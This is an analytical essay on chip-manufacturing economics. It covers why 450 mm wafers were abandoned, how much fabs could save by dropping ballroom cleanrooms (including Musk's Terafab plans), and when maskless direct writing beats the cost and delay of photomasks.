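A wafer's area grows with the square of its diameter. A 300 mm wafer therefore has (300/200)² = 2.25 times the area of a 200 mm wafer, and a 450 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300 mm one. Larger wafers also waste less space at the edge. A common approximation for the number of whole dies that fit on a wafer is

N ≈ πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

where d is the wafer's diameter and A the area of one die. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's, and the second allows for dies that the edge cuts off. Going from 300 to 450 mm gives 2.3 times as many dies of 50 mm². For dies of 800 mm², about the size of a large AI processor, the number rises from 65 to 163, or 2.5 times, so AI chips would have gained more than most.

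A robot takes about as long to load a large wafer as a small one, but how processing time changes with wafer size depends on the tool. George's 2009 MIT thesis, *Understanding the Effects of Larger Wafers on the Global Semiconductor Equipment Supply*, divides tools into two groups. Most deposition, etching and cleaning tools treat the whole wafer at once, so their time per wafer barely changes with its size. "Beam" tools work on one part of the wafer at a time, so larger wafers take longer. They include scanners, some inspection tools and, at least in the past, ion implanters.

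### How the saving shrinks

The lithography specialist Chris Mack used this difference to estimate what 450 mm wafers would save. In Mack's *Why 450-mm Wafers?* (2012), an etching step costs 30% more on a wafer with 2.25 times the area, which makes it 1.3/2.25 = 0.58 times as expensive per chip. Lithography costs the same per chip as before. If s is the share of the total cost that comes from per-area steps, the new cost per chip is

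C = s + 0.58 × (1 − s)

times the old one, and the saving is 0.42 × (1 − s). The per-area steps then make up a larger share of the lower total, so the next increase saves less. The table starts from a share of 35%, Mack's upper figure for lithography at 200 mm, and includes a 675 mm wafer that nobody has proposed.

| Change of wafer | Per-area share before | Saving per chip | Per-area share after |
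|---|---|---|---|
| 200 to 300 mm | 35% | 27% | 48% |
| 300 to 450 mm | 48% | 22% | 62% |
| 450 to 675 mm | 62% | 16% | 74% |

Mack expected 450 mm to save 20% at best. If multipatterning raised lithography's share to 75%, the saving would be only about 10%.

That looks too pessimistic now. *Die Size And Reticle Conundrum* puts lithography at nearly a third of the cost of processing a 5 nm-class wafer, although SemiAnalysis deliberately altered the figures before publishing them. If lithography's share is one third, the model gives a saving of 28%. Inspection and implantation would reduce the saving somewhat.

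Treating the cost of lithography as fixed is also a harsh assumption. Paul Farrar, who ran the 450 mm development programme, said that lithography on 300 mm wafers was 1.32 times as fast as on 200 mm wafers when it was introduced, and 2.15 times as fast five years later. McLellan (2014), in *The State of 450mm Wafers. And Intel Gossip*, reported the figures from a conference. But scanner makers would probably have made some of those improvements without a new wafer size.

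Other forecasts differed mainly on the same point. ISMI, a research group run by chipmakers, projected a saving of 32%, assuming that every tool, including scanners, would turn out 2.3 times as many chips. Jones (2010), in *Setting the record straight on 450mm vs. 300mm*, calculated a saving of 29% if all tools kept their speed in wafers per hour, but 14% with the toolmakers' lower speed estimates for beam tools. Jones expected these savings to rise to as much as 37% and 22% once blank wafers became cheaper.

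George reports that a 450 mm silicon ingot would weigh up to a tonne and that the wafers had to be thicker to keep them from sagging. ISMI expected a blank 450 mm wafer to cost 5.5 times as much as a 300 mm blank in the long run, or about 2.4 times as much per unit area. Since blanks were only 7% of the cost of a finished wafer, this reduced the saving from larger wafers without eliminating it.

### The toolmakers pay for 300 mm

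Intel led the change to 150 mm wafers and paid for much of the work, and IBM did the same at 200 mm. For 300 mm, toolmakers agreed to fund all development of new machines, while chipmakers paid to test and qualify them. George cites a VLSI Research estimate that 300 mm development cost $11.6 billion, compared with $1.3 billion for 200 mm.

Part of that increase was avoidable. The industry agreed on the new size in 1995 and set a launch date of 1998, which left little time, and three separate groups were setting requirements at once. Motorola wanted boxes of 13 wafers because it made many different products, while most memory makers wanted 25. They never settled on one standard, so toolmakers had to support both. Fabs also needed automated handling because a full box of wafers was now too heavy for people to carry safely.

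Toolmakers also had to develop many 300 mm tools twice, because the chipmakers' consortia asked for the first ones to run an older process that was out of date before many of the tools were sold. A toolmaker that started late could save money, but no fab could open until every kind of tool was ready, and the scanners were late. The Asian financial crisis of 1997 then delayed orders, and the dot-com crash cut them after a brief boom in 2000.

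Chipmakers still benefited from the move to 300 mm wafers. Jones (2009) reports in *Status and trends in 300mm manufacturing* that Intel had saved $4 billion on new capacity by the end of 2003. Jones estimates that equipment for a 300 mm plant cost about 60% as much as equipment for a 200 mm plant with the same output. By the second quarter of 2008, the industry was processing more silicon on 300 mm wafers than on 200 mm ones.

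Toolmakers had spent nearly $12 billion on a change that reduced the equipment customers needed for a given output of chips. At 60% of the old cost per chip, customers had to buy 67% more capacity just to keep equipment sales level. That might have happened quickly in the 1990s, when chip sales were growing at about 14% a year, but growth had slowed to around 6%. George thought in 2009 that toolmakers were only then seeing a return. A supplier of blank wafers told McLellan over dinner in 2014 that it had taken them 20 years, which is anecdotal but also suggests a slow return.

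### The push for 450 mm

Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed in May 2008 to aim for a 450 mm pilot line in 2012. Intel's announcement, *Intel, Samsung, TSMC Reach Agreement for 450mm Wafer Manufacturing Transition* (2008), argued that larger wafers had always reduced costs and that common standards would make development cheaper this time. It did not specify how the companies would split the costs with their suppliers.

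SEMI, the toolmakers' trade association, disputed the forecast savings and objected to the cost. *The economic realities of 450mm* (Ellis, 2010) cited estimates of $25–30 billion for research and development. SEMI expected the whole equipment industry to earn $20.7 billion in 2010 and spend about 15% of it, or $3.1 billion, on all research. At that rate, even $25 billion equalled about eight years of the industry's research spending, most of which was already going into smaller transistors. Two years later, *Execs gather at SEMI ISS* (2012) reported a lower estimate of $15–20 billion from the chief executive of Applied Materials, one of the largest toolmakers.

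Ellis also pointed out that wafer processing made up only about 15% of a microprocessor's price, so a 30% saving on processing would take less than 5% off the price. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because 4.5% of the chip industry's 2007 sales of $268 billion is $12 billion a year, enough to repay $25 billion in about two years. But only a few very large fabs would have used the new wafers, and their owners would have received the money.

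The chipmakers eventually put in some money. In 2011 Intel, Samsung, TSMC, IBM and GlobalFoundries joined New York State in the Global 450 Consortium (G450C) in Albany, which Farrar managed. Fudzilla's *ASML pulls plug on new generation of computer chips* reports that the consortium had a budget of about $825 million over five years, a little more than half of it from equipment suppliers, and that the state pledged another $200 million. Intel and TSMC also invested in ASML, partly to speed up the development of 450 mm scanners.

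G450C made good technical progress, with 34 tools in its Albany cleanroom by the end of 2013 and plans for volume production in 2018 or 2019. Farrar did not expect fundamental technical limits, but he said that "if this isn't cheaper, no one is going to do it," according to Semiconductor Digest.

### TSMC, ASML and Intel pull back

By then TSMC had already changed its mind. In about March 2013, Shang-Yi Chiang, who ran its research and development, told the company's founder, Morris Chang, that TSMC should stop promoting 450 mm. His account is in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022), which SemiWiki quotes at length. Chiang thought the main purpose of larger wafers was that "a big guy can squeeze the small guy out". They had once helped TSMC against smaller foundries, but its remaining competitors, Intel and Samsung, were both bigger, and the project would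 tie up a larger share of TSMC's engineers than of Intel's.

Chang held more than ten internal meetings and sent Chiang to consult the toolmakers before agreeing. At a trade fair that year, Chiang told Bill Holt, Intel's head of manufacturing, of the decision, and Holt "was very upset and walked away". TSMC said publicly that it was giving priority to advanced technology. This account is one participant's memory nine years later, but it fits what Mack had guessed from outside in 2012. Semiconductor Engineering's *Why the Big Players Like 450mm Wafers*, a version of Mack's essay, argued that the largest chipmakers wanted 450 mm partly because it would drive out companies too small to fill a 450 mm fab.

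ASML then paused development of its 450 mm scanner. Its spokesperson said the programme was not dead and would follow customer demand, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *WWK: ASML Pauses 450 mm Development*. Nikon was still working on a 450 mm scanner, but chipmakers were also waiting for EUV and were unwilling to introduce a new light source and a new wafer size at the same time.

In 2014, Intel had an empty fab shell in Arizona, called Fab 42, and too little work for its existing fabs, so it no longer had a reason to hurry and moved its people off 450 mm. G450C closed at the end of 2016. DV Hardware's *Foundries no longer keen to switch to 450mm wafers* (2017) reports that its members called the programme a success with the wrong timing. Hutcheson, the analyst who later assessed Substrate's X-ray machine, said in McGrath's *No Sign of 450mm on the Horizon* (2017) that 450 mm was "probably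 dead for another five to 10 years". McLellan's *Whatever Happened to 450mm Wafers?* (2022) says that the only 450 mm fab had closed for good and that McLellan knew of no remaining development. Nearly ten years after Hutcheson's forecast, 300 mm is still the largest wafer size in production.

### A saving that nobody would finance

The 450 mm wafer would probably have reduced the cost of a chip by 10% to 30%. The gain was smaller than at 300 mm and the development bill about twice as large, but the way the two were divided between chipmakers and toolmakers hurt the project more. If a 450 mm tool sold for 1.3 times the price of a 300 mm one, as chipmakers hoped, they would get nearly all the benefit. At 2.25 times the price, a tool that processes the whole wafer at once would save them nothing on equipment. A price of about 1.8 times would have shared the benefit roughly equally, but toolmakers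 were poorly placed to get it because a handful of buyers dominated the market and toolmakers competed mainly on price.

George compares the toolmakers' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects do best together by staying silent but each gains by betraying the other. By this reasoning, toolmakers as a group would have done better to refuse to build 450 mm machines, but any one of them might have won customers by building them while its rivals held back. The comparison is flawed in an important way, because a toolmaker acting alone would not have gained. A fab needs every kind of tool, so a company that built a 450 mm etcher would have had no one to sell it to unless others built the rest. Each toolmaker could therefore safely wait. George nevertheless expected the change to happen, and thought the surviving toolmakers would be healthier after weaker ones had left the market.

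Two of the old objections to 450 mm wafers are much weaker in 2026. Hutcheson argued that demand was too low to fill 450 mm fabs without shutting 300 mm ones, but AI has since raised demand. TSMC also no longer has to fear that Intel will outspend it. But toolmakers would have to redesign nearly every machine while they struggle to deliver the existing ones, so larger wafers would be a poor way to get more AI chips soon.

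Chipmakers stopped enlarging the wafer but kept building bigger fabs for 300 mm wafers, which adds capacity without requiring suppliers to develop a new set of tools. The abandonment of the 450 mm wafer therefore doesn't show that smaller is better.

### What smaller wafers lose

A tool for smaller wafers processes less area per hour than a 300 mm tool if both handle the same number of wafers. To match the equipment cost per unit area of a $10 million 300 mm tool, the smaller tool's price has to fall in proportion to the wafer's area. The table compares that break-even price with actual or likely prices. The 200 mm figure applies Mack's 30% rule in reverse, and the 100 mm figure assumes that a $10 million InchFab line has 20 tools.

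| Wafer diameter | Area compared with 300 mm | Break-even price of a tool | Actual or likely price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 mm | 1/2.25 | $4.4 million | $7.7 million |
| 100 mm | 1/9 | $1.1 million | $500,000 |
| 12.5 mm (Minimal Fab) | 1/576 | $17,000 | $270,000–400,000 |

Scaling down a conventional tool is uneconomical. Because InchFab designed its tools to be cheap from the start, they would beat the large tool on equipment cost per unit area if they matched its speed. InchFab publishes no wafers-per-hour figures, however, and its tools may well be slower, since a production tool often has several chambers working in parallel. At a quarter of the speed, InchFab's equipment would cost nearly twice as much per unit area as the large tool. The large tool also meets tighter tolerances, which a processor maker needs but a sensor maker may not.

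The Minimal Fab's tools would have to process wafers 16 to 23 times as fast as the 300 mm tool to break even. In Hara's 2013 trial they averaged only about five wafers an hour, slower than most production tools, and no plausible price cut would make up for so large a shortfall.

Per-area steps are the exception, because a beam that takes hours to draw a pattern costs about the same per square centimetre on a wafer of any size. If such steps made up 90% of the cost, and all the others became four times as expensive per unit area on a smaller wafer, the total cost per unit area would rise by only 30%. Small wafers therefore suit slow direct writing much better than fast scanners.

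Small wafers are poorly suited to large dies. A 100 mm wafer has room for only four dies of 26 by 31 mm on a straight grid, which leaves about 60% of the silicon unused. On a 300 mm wafer, about a quarter is unused.

A new small wafer size needs a complete set of tools, just as 450 mm did. The Minimal Fab's developers built such a set, but only for simple chips. Toolmakers have already paid to develop 300 mm tools for leading-edge processors, so a company building a small fab for AI chips would do better to buy those tools, use 300 mm wafers, and look for savings in the building and wafer handling.

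## Whether the whole building has to be clean

A company that buys standard 300 mm tools can still try to save money on the building around them. The obvious place to save is the ballroom cleanroom, a large hall where the fab keeps all the air nearly free of particles. Elon Musk thinks chipmakers could do without it if wafers never touched the air in the room. Leading-edge fabs already seal wafers off from that air for most of the production cycle, so the disagreement is about how much the clean hall still helps.

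### How dirt ruins a chip

A particle 0.1 µm across is about a thousandth of the width of a human hair, but it covers four neighbouring wires at TSMC's tightest pitch of 23 nm. If it lands on the resist before exposure, it blocks the light and leaves a break or a bridge in the pattern. During etching, it shields the film underneath. A particle buried under a new film leaves a bump, which can throw the next layer out of focus. Wet cleaning removes many particles but can't reach buried ones.

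Gas molecules pass through a particle filter and do a different kind of damage. In most modern resists, light releases a little acid, which makes the exposed areas soluble when the wafer is baked. Around 1990, IBM researchers found that a few parts per billion of ammonia-like vapour could neutralise the acid at the surface and leave a skin that the developer didn't dissolve. Boron from glass-fibre filters can settle on silicon and change its doping. Oily vapours leave carbon on wafers and on the mirrors of EUV scanners.

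Moisture harms wafers mainly between steps. Bare silicon grows a thin oxide in damp air, which adds resistance between the silicon and a metal contact. Etching leaves traces of chlorine or bromine on the wafer, which form acids with water that corrode the metal. Fabs therefore limit how long a wafer may wait between certain steps.

### What the cleanliness classes mean

The international standard ISO 14644-1 classifies air by the number of particles in a cubic metre. For class N, the limit on particles of diameter D (in micrometres) or larger is

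C = 10^N × (0.1/D)^2.08

Each class therefore allows ten times as many particles as the class below it. The table also gives a rough estimate of how many would land on an uncovered 300 mm wafer, assuming they drift onto it at 0.01 mm a second. Static charge on the wafer can make the real number much higher.

| ISO class | Particles of 0.1 µm or more per m³ | Landing on a wafer per hour | Where fabs typically have it |
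|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.025 | The best sealed enclosures |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2.5 | Around the wafer in a tool's front end |
| 5 | 100,000 | 250 | The main hall |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 2,500 | A less strict hall |
| 9 | 1,000,000,000 | 2.5 million | An ordinary room |

One second in ordinary room air would leave about one particle per cm² on a wafer. If a tenth of those particles caused fatal defects, they would add 0.1 defects per cm², enough to cut the yield of an 8 cm² die to 45%.

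A clean hall is also not enough to keep wafers clean. A wafer left uncovered in ISO 5 air for a three-month production cycle would collect about 550,000 particles.

### How a ballroom cleanroom works

Fans push air down through filters in the ceiling and out through a perforated floor. At 0.4 m a second, the air crosses a hall 4 m high in ten seconds and carries away most loose particles. It then passes through the level below, which usually holds pumps and pipes, and returns to the ceiling through shafts at the sides. The fab keeps the hall at slightly higher pressure than its surroundings so that air leaks out instead of in. Workers wear full suits because a moving person can shed millions of particles a minute.

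The fans use less power than the size of the hall suggests. Full filter coverage over Exyte's 40,000 m² cleanroom would mean moving 16,000 m³ of air a second. If the loop resists the flow with a pressure of 200 Pa and the fans are 50% efficient, they need

16,000 × 200 / 0.5 = 6.4 MW

Many halls now have filters over only about a quarter of the ceiling, which would reduce the fans' power to 1.6 MW. A large leading-edge fab can draw 100 MW or more, so the fans would take less than 2% of its electricity. Published figures for "cleanroom energy" are often many times higher because they include the cooling plant and the fresh air that replaces what the tools exhaust. Most of that load comes from the tools and would remain in an ordinary building.

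The cleanroom's share of construction cost is harder to isolate because Exyte's figure of $4–6 billion for the facility also covers the structure, power, water and gases. If the parts that exist only to clean the air made up a quarter of a $5 billion facility, they would cost $1.25 billion, or about 6% of a $20 billion fab. That comes to about $31,000 per m² of cleanroom, which is probably too high.

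### From a clean room to a clean box

In the early 1980s, engineers at Hewlett-Packard, among them Mihir Parikh and Ulrich Kaempf, began shielding the wafers from particles instead of relying on a clean room. They reasoned that a small volume of still air stays clean if nothing inside it sheds particles. Their standard mechanical interface (SMIF) put a cassette of wafers in a sealed plastic box with a door in its base.

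An operator sets the box on a docking port on top of a tool's enclosure, so that the door of the box rests on a matching door in the port. The two doors latch together, trapping the dust on their outer faces between them. An elevator then lowers both doors and the cassette into the enclosure without exposing the wafers to the room's air.

The enclosure is a minienvironment, a small sealed space with its own fan and filter. Clean air flows out through any gaps, so the enclosure doesn't have to be airtight. It can reach ISO 1 to 3 at modest cost because the fan and filter have only a few cubic metres of air to clean.

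For 300 mm wafers, the industry moved the pod's door to the front. The front-opening unified pod (FOUP) usually holds 25 wafers, and vehicles on ceiling rails carry it between tools. At the tool, suction holds the pod's door against the port's door while two keys turn the latches. The port pulls both doors inward and down, and a robot takes out one wafer at a time.

Even when a wafer pod (FOUP) is sealed, its plastic slowly releases water it has absorbed, and freshly etched wafers give off corrosive vapours. Many fabs therefore blow nitrogen through valves in the pod's base while it waits. This drives out moisture, oxygen and vapours, so wafers can wait longer between sensitive steps.

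These changes let fabs run the hall at a lower standard of cleanliness. Leading fabs of the late 1980s were building work areas to about ISO 3, while a 300 mm fab can typically run its hall at ISO 5 or 6. Those classes allow 100 to 1,000 times as many particles in the same volume of air, even though the chips made there have far finer features.

### The Minimal Fab's docking chamber

The Minimal Fab takes this approach furthest. Its tools can stand in a room its developers label class 1,000,000 on an older American scale, roughly ISO 9, and operators need no special clothing. Hara and colleagues credit local clean technology for this. The wafer is always sealed inside its carrying container (called a shuttle), the tool's loading chamber or the process chamber.

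A flange on the shuttle presses against an O-ring on the tool, as Hara, Noda and Maekawa describe in the 2024 JSAP abstracts. This closes off a space of a few cubic centimetres between shuttle and tool, which the tool can flush with gas or pump out in seconds. The wafer then passes into the loading chamber, which stays under vacuum, and on into the process chamber. The system, which its developers call PLAD (particle lock air-tight docking), keeps out gas molecules as well as particles.

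This also saves time. A vacuum chamber can take hours to recover after being opened to the air, so conventional tools also use intermediate chambers, though much bigger ones. The Minimal Fab's sputtering tool moves a wafer from the shuttle into its main chamber in 15 to 30 seconds and can start the plasma within a minute.

The shuttle can hold a vacuum, and in 2024 Hara's group was starting to develop vacuum transfer between tools. That would keep oxygen and water away from the wafer for the whole process. Vacuum transfer would be much harder with 300 mm wafers. A FOUP's door has an area of roughly 0.1 m², so if the FOUP held a vacuum, the atmosphere would press on the door with a force equal to the weight of about a tonne. On a lid 3 cm across, the force is equal to the weight of 7 kg.

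The Minimal Fab has made working chips in an ordinary room, but its transistors are far too coarse to show whether this would work at 2 nm. Isolating wafers from the room hasn't solved all its contamination problems. In the drying test, particles got onto the wafer inside a sealed tool full of nitrogen. Hongoh and Hara also suspect that contamination builds up while wafers wait between steps, but their ten-wafer experiment is weak evidence for this.

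### Musk's bet

On the podcast *Moonshots* in January 2026, Musk bet that Tesla will have a 2 nm fab in which "I can eat a cheeseburger and smoke a cigar" (Leong, 2026, *Musk Says Tesla Will Build A 2nm Dirty Fab*). He argued that chipmakers should limit the clean space to the equipment instead of cleaning the whole building, and that this would save on air purification and the time workers spend putting on suits.

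Many engineers reacted with scorn. 差评's *想让黄仁勋当CEO* (2026), a Chinese technology column, quotes an unnamed engineer who said the remark showed that Musk knew nothing about semiconductor physics. The insult is unfair, because Musk proposed extending what fabs have done since SMIF. Hornbeck (2026) gives a more useful answer in *Why does Elon Musk think he can eat cheeseburgers*. Hornbeck points out that many fabs already move wafers in FOUPs and accepts that better enclosures could reduce reliance on huge cleanrooms, but doubts that enclosures could replace those cleanrooms for leading-edge chips.

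Fabs already isolate wafers, which shows that the principle works at 2 nm. But it also means that they have already made much of the saving, and that Musk would be removing the second layer of protection, the clean hall. To get ISO 1 air around a wafer in an ISO 5 hall, the enclosure has to cut the number of particles 10,000-fold. In an ordinary room it has to cut the number 100-million-fold, and every worn seal or badly docked pod lets in 10,000 times as many particles as it would in the ISO 5 hall.

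Maintenance is a harder problem. Technicians regularly open process chambers to replace worn parts and clean off deposits, and the walls of an open chamber collect whatever is in the air. Afterward, they pump the chamber down and run test wafers until the particle count falls. If each of 2,000 tools needs opening every two weeks, that is about 140 openings a day. A fab without a clean hall could put a portable filtered tent around each open tool, or swap out whole modules and service them in a small clean workshop. Both are feasible, but toolmakers would have to redesign many machines to make either approach quick, and a botched job would contaminate every wafer that followed.

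Optics and photomasks need protection too. A particle on a wafer usually ruins one chip, while one on a photomask prints the same fault at every exposure. If the die fills the whole exposure area, as a large AI processor nearly does, one fatal particle on the mask ruins every chip on every wafer until someone finds it. Fabs already carry EUV masks in a pod inside another pod, and the scanner keeps its mirrors in a vacuum chamber. Mistakes with these parts do more damage, but the parts don't require a clean hall in normal operation.

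Smoking a cigar in the building would be worse than eating a cheeseburger there, because tobacco smoke contains ammonia and nicotine, which can both neutralise the acid in resist. It also contains oily vapours that stick to surfaces. Particle filters would not stop any of these gases, so every enclosure would need chemical filters and very good seals.

### What Terafab's documents show

Terafab's tax filings list cleanrooms. Terafab AI's *Description of Eligible Property*, which covers the first phase in one of two school districts, includes "fab facilities, clean rooms, sub-fabs" among the planned buildings. The equipment list has filtration and air-handling systems for cleanrooms, as well as robots and automated material handling. Terafab's *Project Description* says that each of up to four phases would contain the same types of buildings and equipment.

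The filings don't establish how big or how clean the rooms will be. A company applying for tax relief has good reason to list everything it might build, and a cleanroom could be anything from a small workshop for open tools to a conventional ballroom. But the filings do show that the project had not committed to a fab without cleanrooms by June 2026, when the Texas Comptroller's *Recommendation for Approval for Limitation on Taxable Value of Property* (2026) endorsed the first application.

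Tesla's hiring is consistent with this. In a spring 2026 job advertisement, *Sr. Facilities Infrastructure Engineer, Terafab*, Tesla asks for experience in designing and building cleanrooms. The engineer would set up monitoring of particles, humidity and airborne molecules, and should know how to accommodate SMIF pods, FOUPs and overhead transport. Tesla also wants someone who will challenge "industry norms", so a smaller or less strict cleanroom than usual is quite possible.

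The Austin building is less informative. According to Zabalist's *Austin Semiconductor Fab*, which copies the state register, Tesla registered a building of 489,600 square feet (45,500 m²) in August 2026, with completion due in December 2029. The entry doesn't mention cleanrooms. It lists the project's value as $50,000, clearly a placeholder, so the completion date may be one too.

### How much dropping the hall would save

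The 6% estimated above is close to the most a leading-edge fab could save on construction, because its tools would still need a solid floor, cooling, exhaust, water, gases and power. Most of the infrastructure supporting a cleanroom serves the tools and would stay. Hornbeck cites an estimate that each square foot of cleanroom needs about 50 square feet of this infrastructure, but that looks far too high, since Exyte's hall would then need 2 km² of it.

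Replacing filtered ventilation with the ordinary kind might save a net $1 billion on a $20 billion fab. Of that $20 billion, $15 billion goes mostly on tools. If better seals and redesigned service hatches made the tools 7% more expensive, the saving would disappear.

Yield leaves even less room for error. In a fab with 50,000 wafer starts per month, a $1 billion saving spread over five years is about $330 a wafer. A 2 nm wafer sells for about $30,000 and holds at most 87 large dies, so each die is worth about $340. If one extra particle ruined a die on each wafer during the thousand or so process steps, the loss would cancel the saving. Musk's plan therefore saves money only if the enclosures work almost perfectly without a clean hall as a backup.

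The saving in time could be worth nearly as much as the saving in money. SupplyICs allows 9–12 months for the cleanroom and its services. Part of that time goes on pipes, ducts and cables that the tools need anyway, so leaving out the rest of the work might save three to six months. With capital at 8% a year, finishing a $20 billion fab that much earlier is worth up to $400–800 million. Installation might also go faster if workers didn't have to wear cleanroom suits and wipe down everything they bring in, but they would still have to make the roughly 100,000 utility connections that a large fab's tools need.

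Finishing the building earlier helps only if the tools are ready to install. Terafab's first-phase filing puts 63% of its $10.4 billion in 2028, the year Musk hopes to start volume production, which suggests much of the equipment will arrive late in the project. At the Austin test line, however, the unfinished site has delayed the first EUV scanner. Musk says suppliers will speed up deliveries to Terafab, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*. If they do, slow construction will delay the project more. Prefabricated cleanroom modules like those planned for CubeFab could save some of the same months while keeping the clean hall.

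Local protection matters more for small, cheap lines. If a 100 m² cleanroom costs $10,000 per m², it adds $1 million to an InchFab line priced at $10 million, a larger share of the cost than at a leading-edge fab. The customer may also have to find a suitable building and wait for contractors to convert it, a delay that a line designed for an ordinary room avoids. Sensors and power devices with coarse features can also survive particles that would ruin a processor.

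## What photomasks cost in money and time

The Minimal Fab's mirrors and Fab2's electron beam both draw a pattern straight from the design file, a method called maskless direct write. This avoids the price of photomasks and the wait for them. The money saved depends mostly on how many wafers share one design, and the time saved matters most when the rest of the work is quick.

### From design file to finished mask

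A mask is usually six inches square and carries its pattern at four times the printed size. Older scanners shine light through a glass mask, while EUV scanners reflect it off a mirrored mask with a patterned dark film on top.

Making a photomask starts with preparing the data. Small shapes blur when a scanner prints them, so software distorts the design in advance to compensate. It then breaks the design into pieces that the writing machine can draw. The eBeam Initiative, an industry group that promotes electron-beam methods, surveyed ten mask makers in 2016–17. On average, they spent more than 21 hours preparing the data for a 7 or 10 nm mask, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Survey*.

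The mask shop then covers a blank plate with resist, draws the pattern with electron beams, develops the resist and etches the film underneath. For EUV, the shop must first map the flaws in the blank so it can position the pattern to avoid them. In a later survey, writing took an average of 12.14 hours with the newest machines (TMCnet, 2020).

Inspectors look for defects, repair them, check the repairs and often repeat the process. In *Mask Technology Faces A New Set Of Challenges*, a 2026 Semiconductor Engineering panel discussion, the lithography consultant Harry Levinson calls this loop the biggest bottleneck. In the 2016–17 survey, delivery took an average of nearly 12 days for a 7 or 10 nm mask and 6 days for a 28 nm one. Writing takes up only about half a day of the 12. EUV masks take longer, and Glen Scheid of the memory maker Micron told the same panel that a late one can severely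 delay the final product.

Some masks also fail. The 2020 survey gave a yield of 91% for EUV masks, up from 64% three years earlier. If a chip needs 25 of them and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance that all 25 come out right the first time is

0.91²⁵ ≈ 9%

A new chip will probably have to wait for at least one replacement, unless yields have improved a lot since 2020.

### What a full set costs

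The mask makers in the 2016–17 survey counted 25 masks in an average set for processes of 130 nm and above, and 76 for processes between 7 and 11 nm. Some sets exceeded 100 masks just before EUV arrived, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*, because multipatterning needs a mask for each exposure. EUV reduced the number of masks but raised the price of each. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations As Key* (2025), Levinson says an EUV mask costs about six times as much as an optical one.

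*Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) collects mask and wafer prices for eight process generations, four of which are in the table. The last row uses Levinson's range of $10–20 million for a complex chip in 2025 and TrendForce's figure of about $30,000 for a 2 nm wafer.

| Process | Mask set | One wafer | Wafers that cost as much as the masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | $105,000 | $790 (200 mm) | 133 |
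| 65 nm | $700,000 | $3,300 | 212 |
| 28 nm | $2.25 million | $7,600 | 296 |
| 16 nm | $5.7 million | $11,100 | 514 |
| Leading edge, 2025 | $10–20 million | $30,000 | 330–670 |

Estimates for the newest processes vary widely. In 2022, SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* projected that mask sets would cost close to $40 million at 3 nm. Sets get cheaper as a process ages. Industry notes hosted by UC Davis put a 65 nm set at $1.5 million when the process was new, more than twice the price in the table. But masks for old processes could become more expensive again because many of the machines that write them are wearing out. Levinson estimates in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change* that a $20 million replacement machine adds $500 in costs for each hour it runs.

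Most of the cost of a leading-edge mask set comes from its EUV masks, which are a minority of the set. If a $15 million set has 55 optical masks and 25 EUV masks at six times the price, each optical mask costs about $73,000 and each EUV mask about $440,000. The EUV masks then account for nearly three quarters of the total, and changing five EUV layers would cost about $2.2 million in masks.

Whether a $10 million mask set is expensive depends on the rest of the design budget. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Disruptive Changes Ahead For Photomasks?*, Levinson describes the mask set as "just a tax" on a product that may cost hundreds of millions of dollars to design. But SemiAnalysis worked with startups that developed whole 7 nm chips, including software, for $50–75 million, and a $10 million set is 13–20% of that budget. For simple, repetitive designs such as Bitcoin miners, Khazraee and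 colleagues found that masks could make up as much as 90% of the one-off cost.

### When it pays to do without masks

Let M be the cost of a mask set and w the amount that maskless writing adds to the cost of each wafer. Over N wafers, going maskless saves M and costs N × w, so it pays only if

N < M / w

The extra cost per wafer of writing patterns with beams instead of using masks depends mainly on how fast the beams can write. If a mask set costs $10 million and beam writing adds $1,000 per wafer, the two methods break even at 10,000 wafers. If beam writing adds $10,000 per wafer, they break even at 1,000.

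A $10 million mask set costs $100,000 per wafer when spread over 100 wafers, more than three times the price of a finished 2 nm wafer. Over 50,000 wafers, it costs $200 per wafer, less than 1% of that price. A maskless tool could therefore be much slower and more expensive to run than a mask-based tool and still save money on 100 wafers, but on 50,000 it would have to nearly match the mask-based tool's speed and cost.

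The same calculation works for a single layer. If writing a layer directly, without a mask, adds $2,000 a wafer, it saves money on runs of fewer than 220 wafers when it replaces a $440,000 EUV mask, but only on runs of fewer than 36 when it replaces a $73,000 optical mask. So the financial case for direct writing is strongest for the layers with the finest features, which are also the hardest to write quickly and accurately. A fab could use masks for the layers its products share and direct writing only for those that differ.

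The formula treats M as a single payment, but EUV masks wear out and need frequent cleaning. Ezequiel Russell of Micron says the company keeps duplicates so that its scanners can keep running while a mask is away. A pellicle, a thin membrane, can keep particles off the pattern, but EUV light has to pass through it twice. At 90% transmission each way, 81% of the light gets through. Russell says the filter that goes with the current type of pellicle loses another 20% of what remains, which leaves about 65%. If the scanner slowed down in proportion, its cost per wafer would rise from about $1,200 to $1,850. The extra $650 is more than three times the mask cost per wafer in the 50,000-wafer case. Micron doesn't use pellicles, but Levinson would probably use one for a large AI processor.

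### Where the wait falls

Designing a new processor usually takes a year or more. Once the design is final, the mask shop makes the masks, the fab processes the first wafers, and engineers package and test the chips. If they find a fault, they correct the design and order new masks for the affected layers.

The table shows how much of that loop the masks account for. The mask times come from the 2016–17 survey, and the other times are assumptions.

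| | Masks | Wafer processing | Packaging and tests | Masks' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge chip, all layers | 12 days | 90 days | 14 days | 10% |
| Leading-edge chip, wiring changes only | 12 days | 35 days | 14 days | 20% |
| Simple chip on a fast prototype line | 6 days | 2 days | 2 days | 60% |

The second row is shorter because fabs can hold back some wafers with finished transistors and add new wiring later. In the third row, a line that can make a simple chip in two days spends most of the loop waiting for masks. Maskless writing therefore suits the Minimal Fab well, but it would help a conventional leading-edge line much less.

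The delay at the leading edge can be even shorter than the table suggests. A fab that prints 80 layers in 90 days needs roughly one new mask a day, so it can start as soon as the first few arrive. Masks for the upper wiring aren't needed until weeks later, so the mask shop can often remake a failed one without holding up the wafers.

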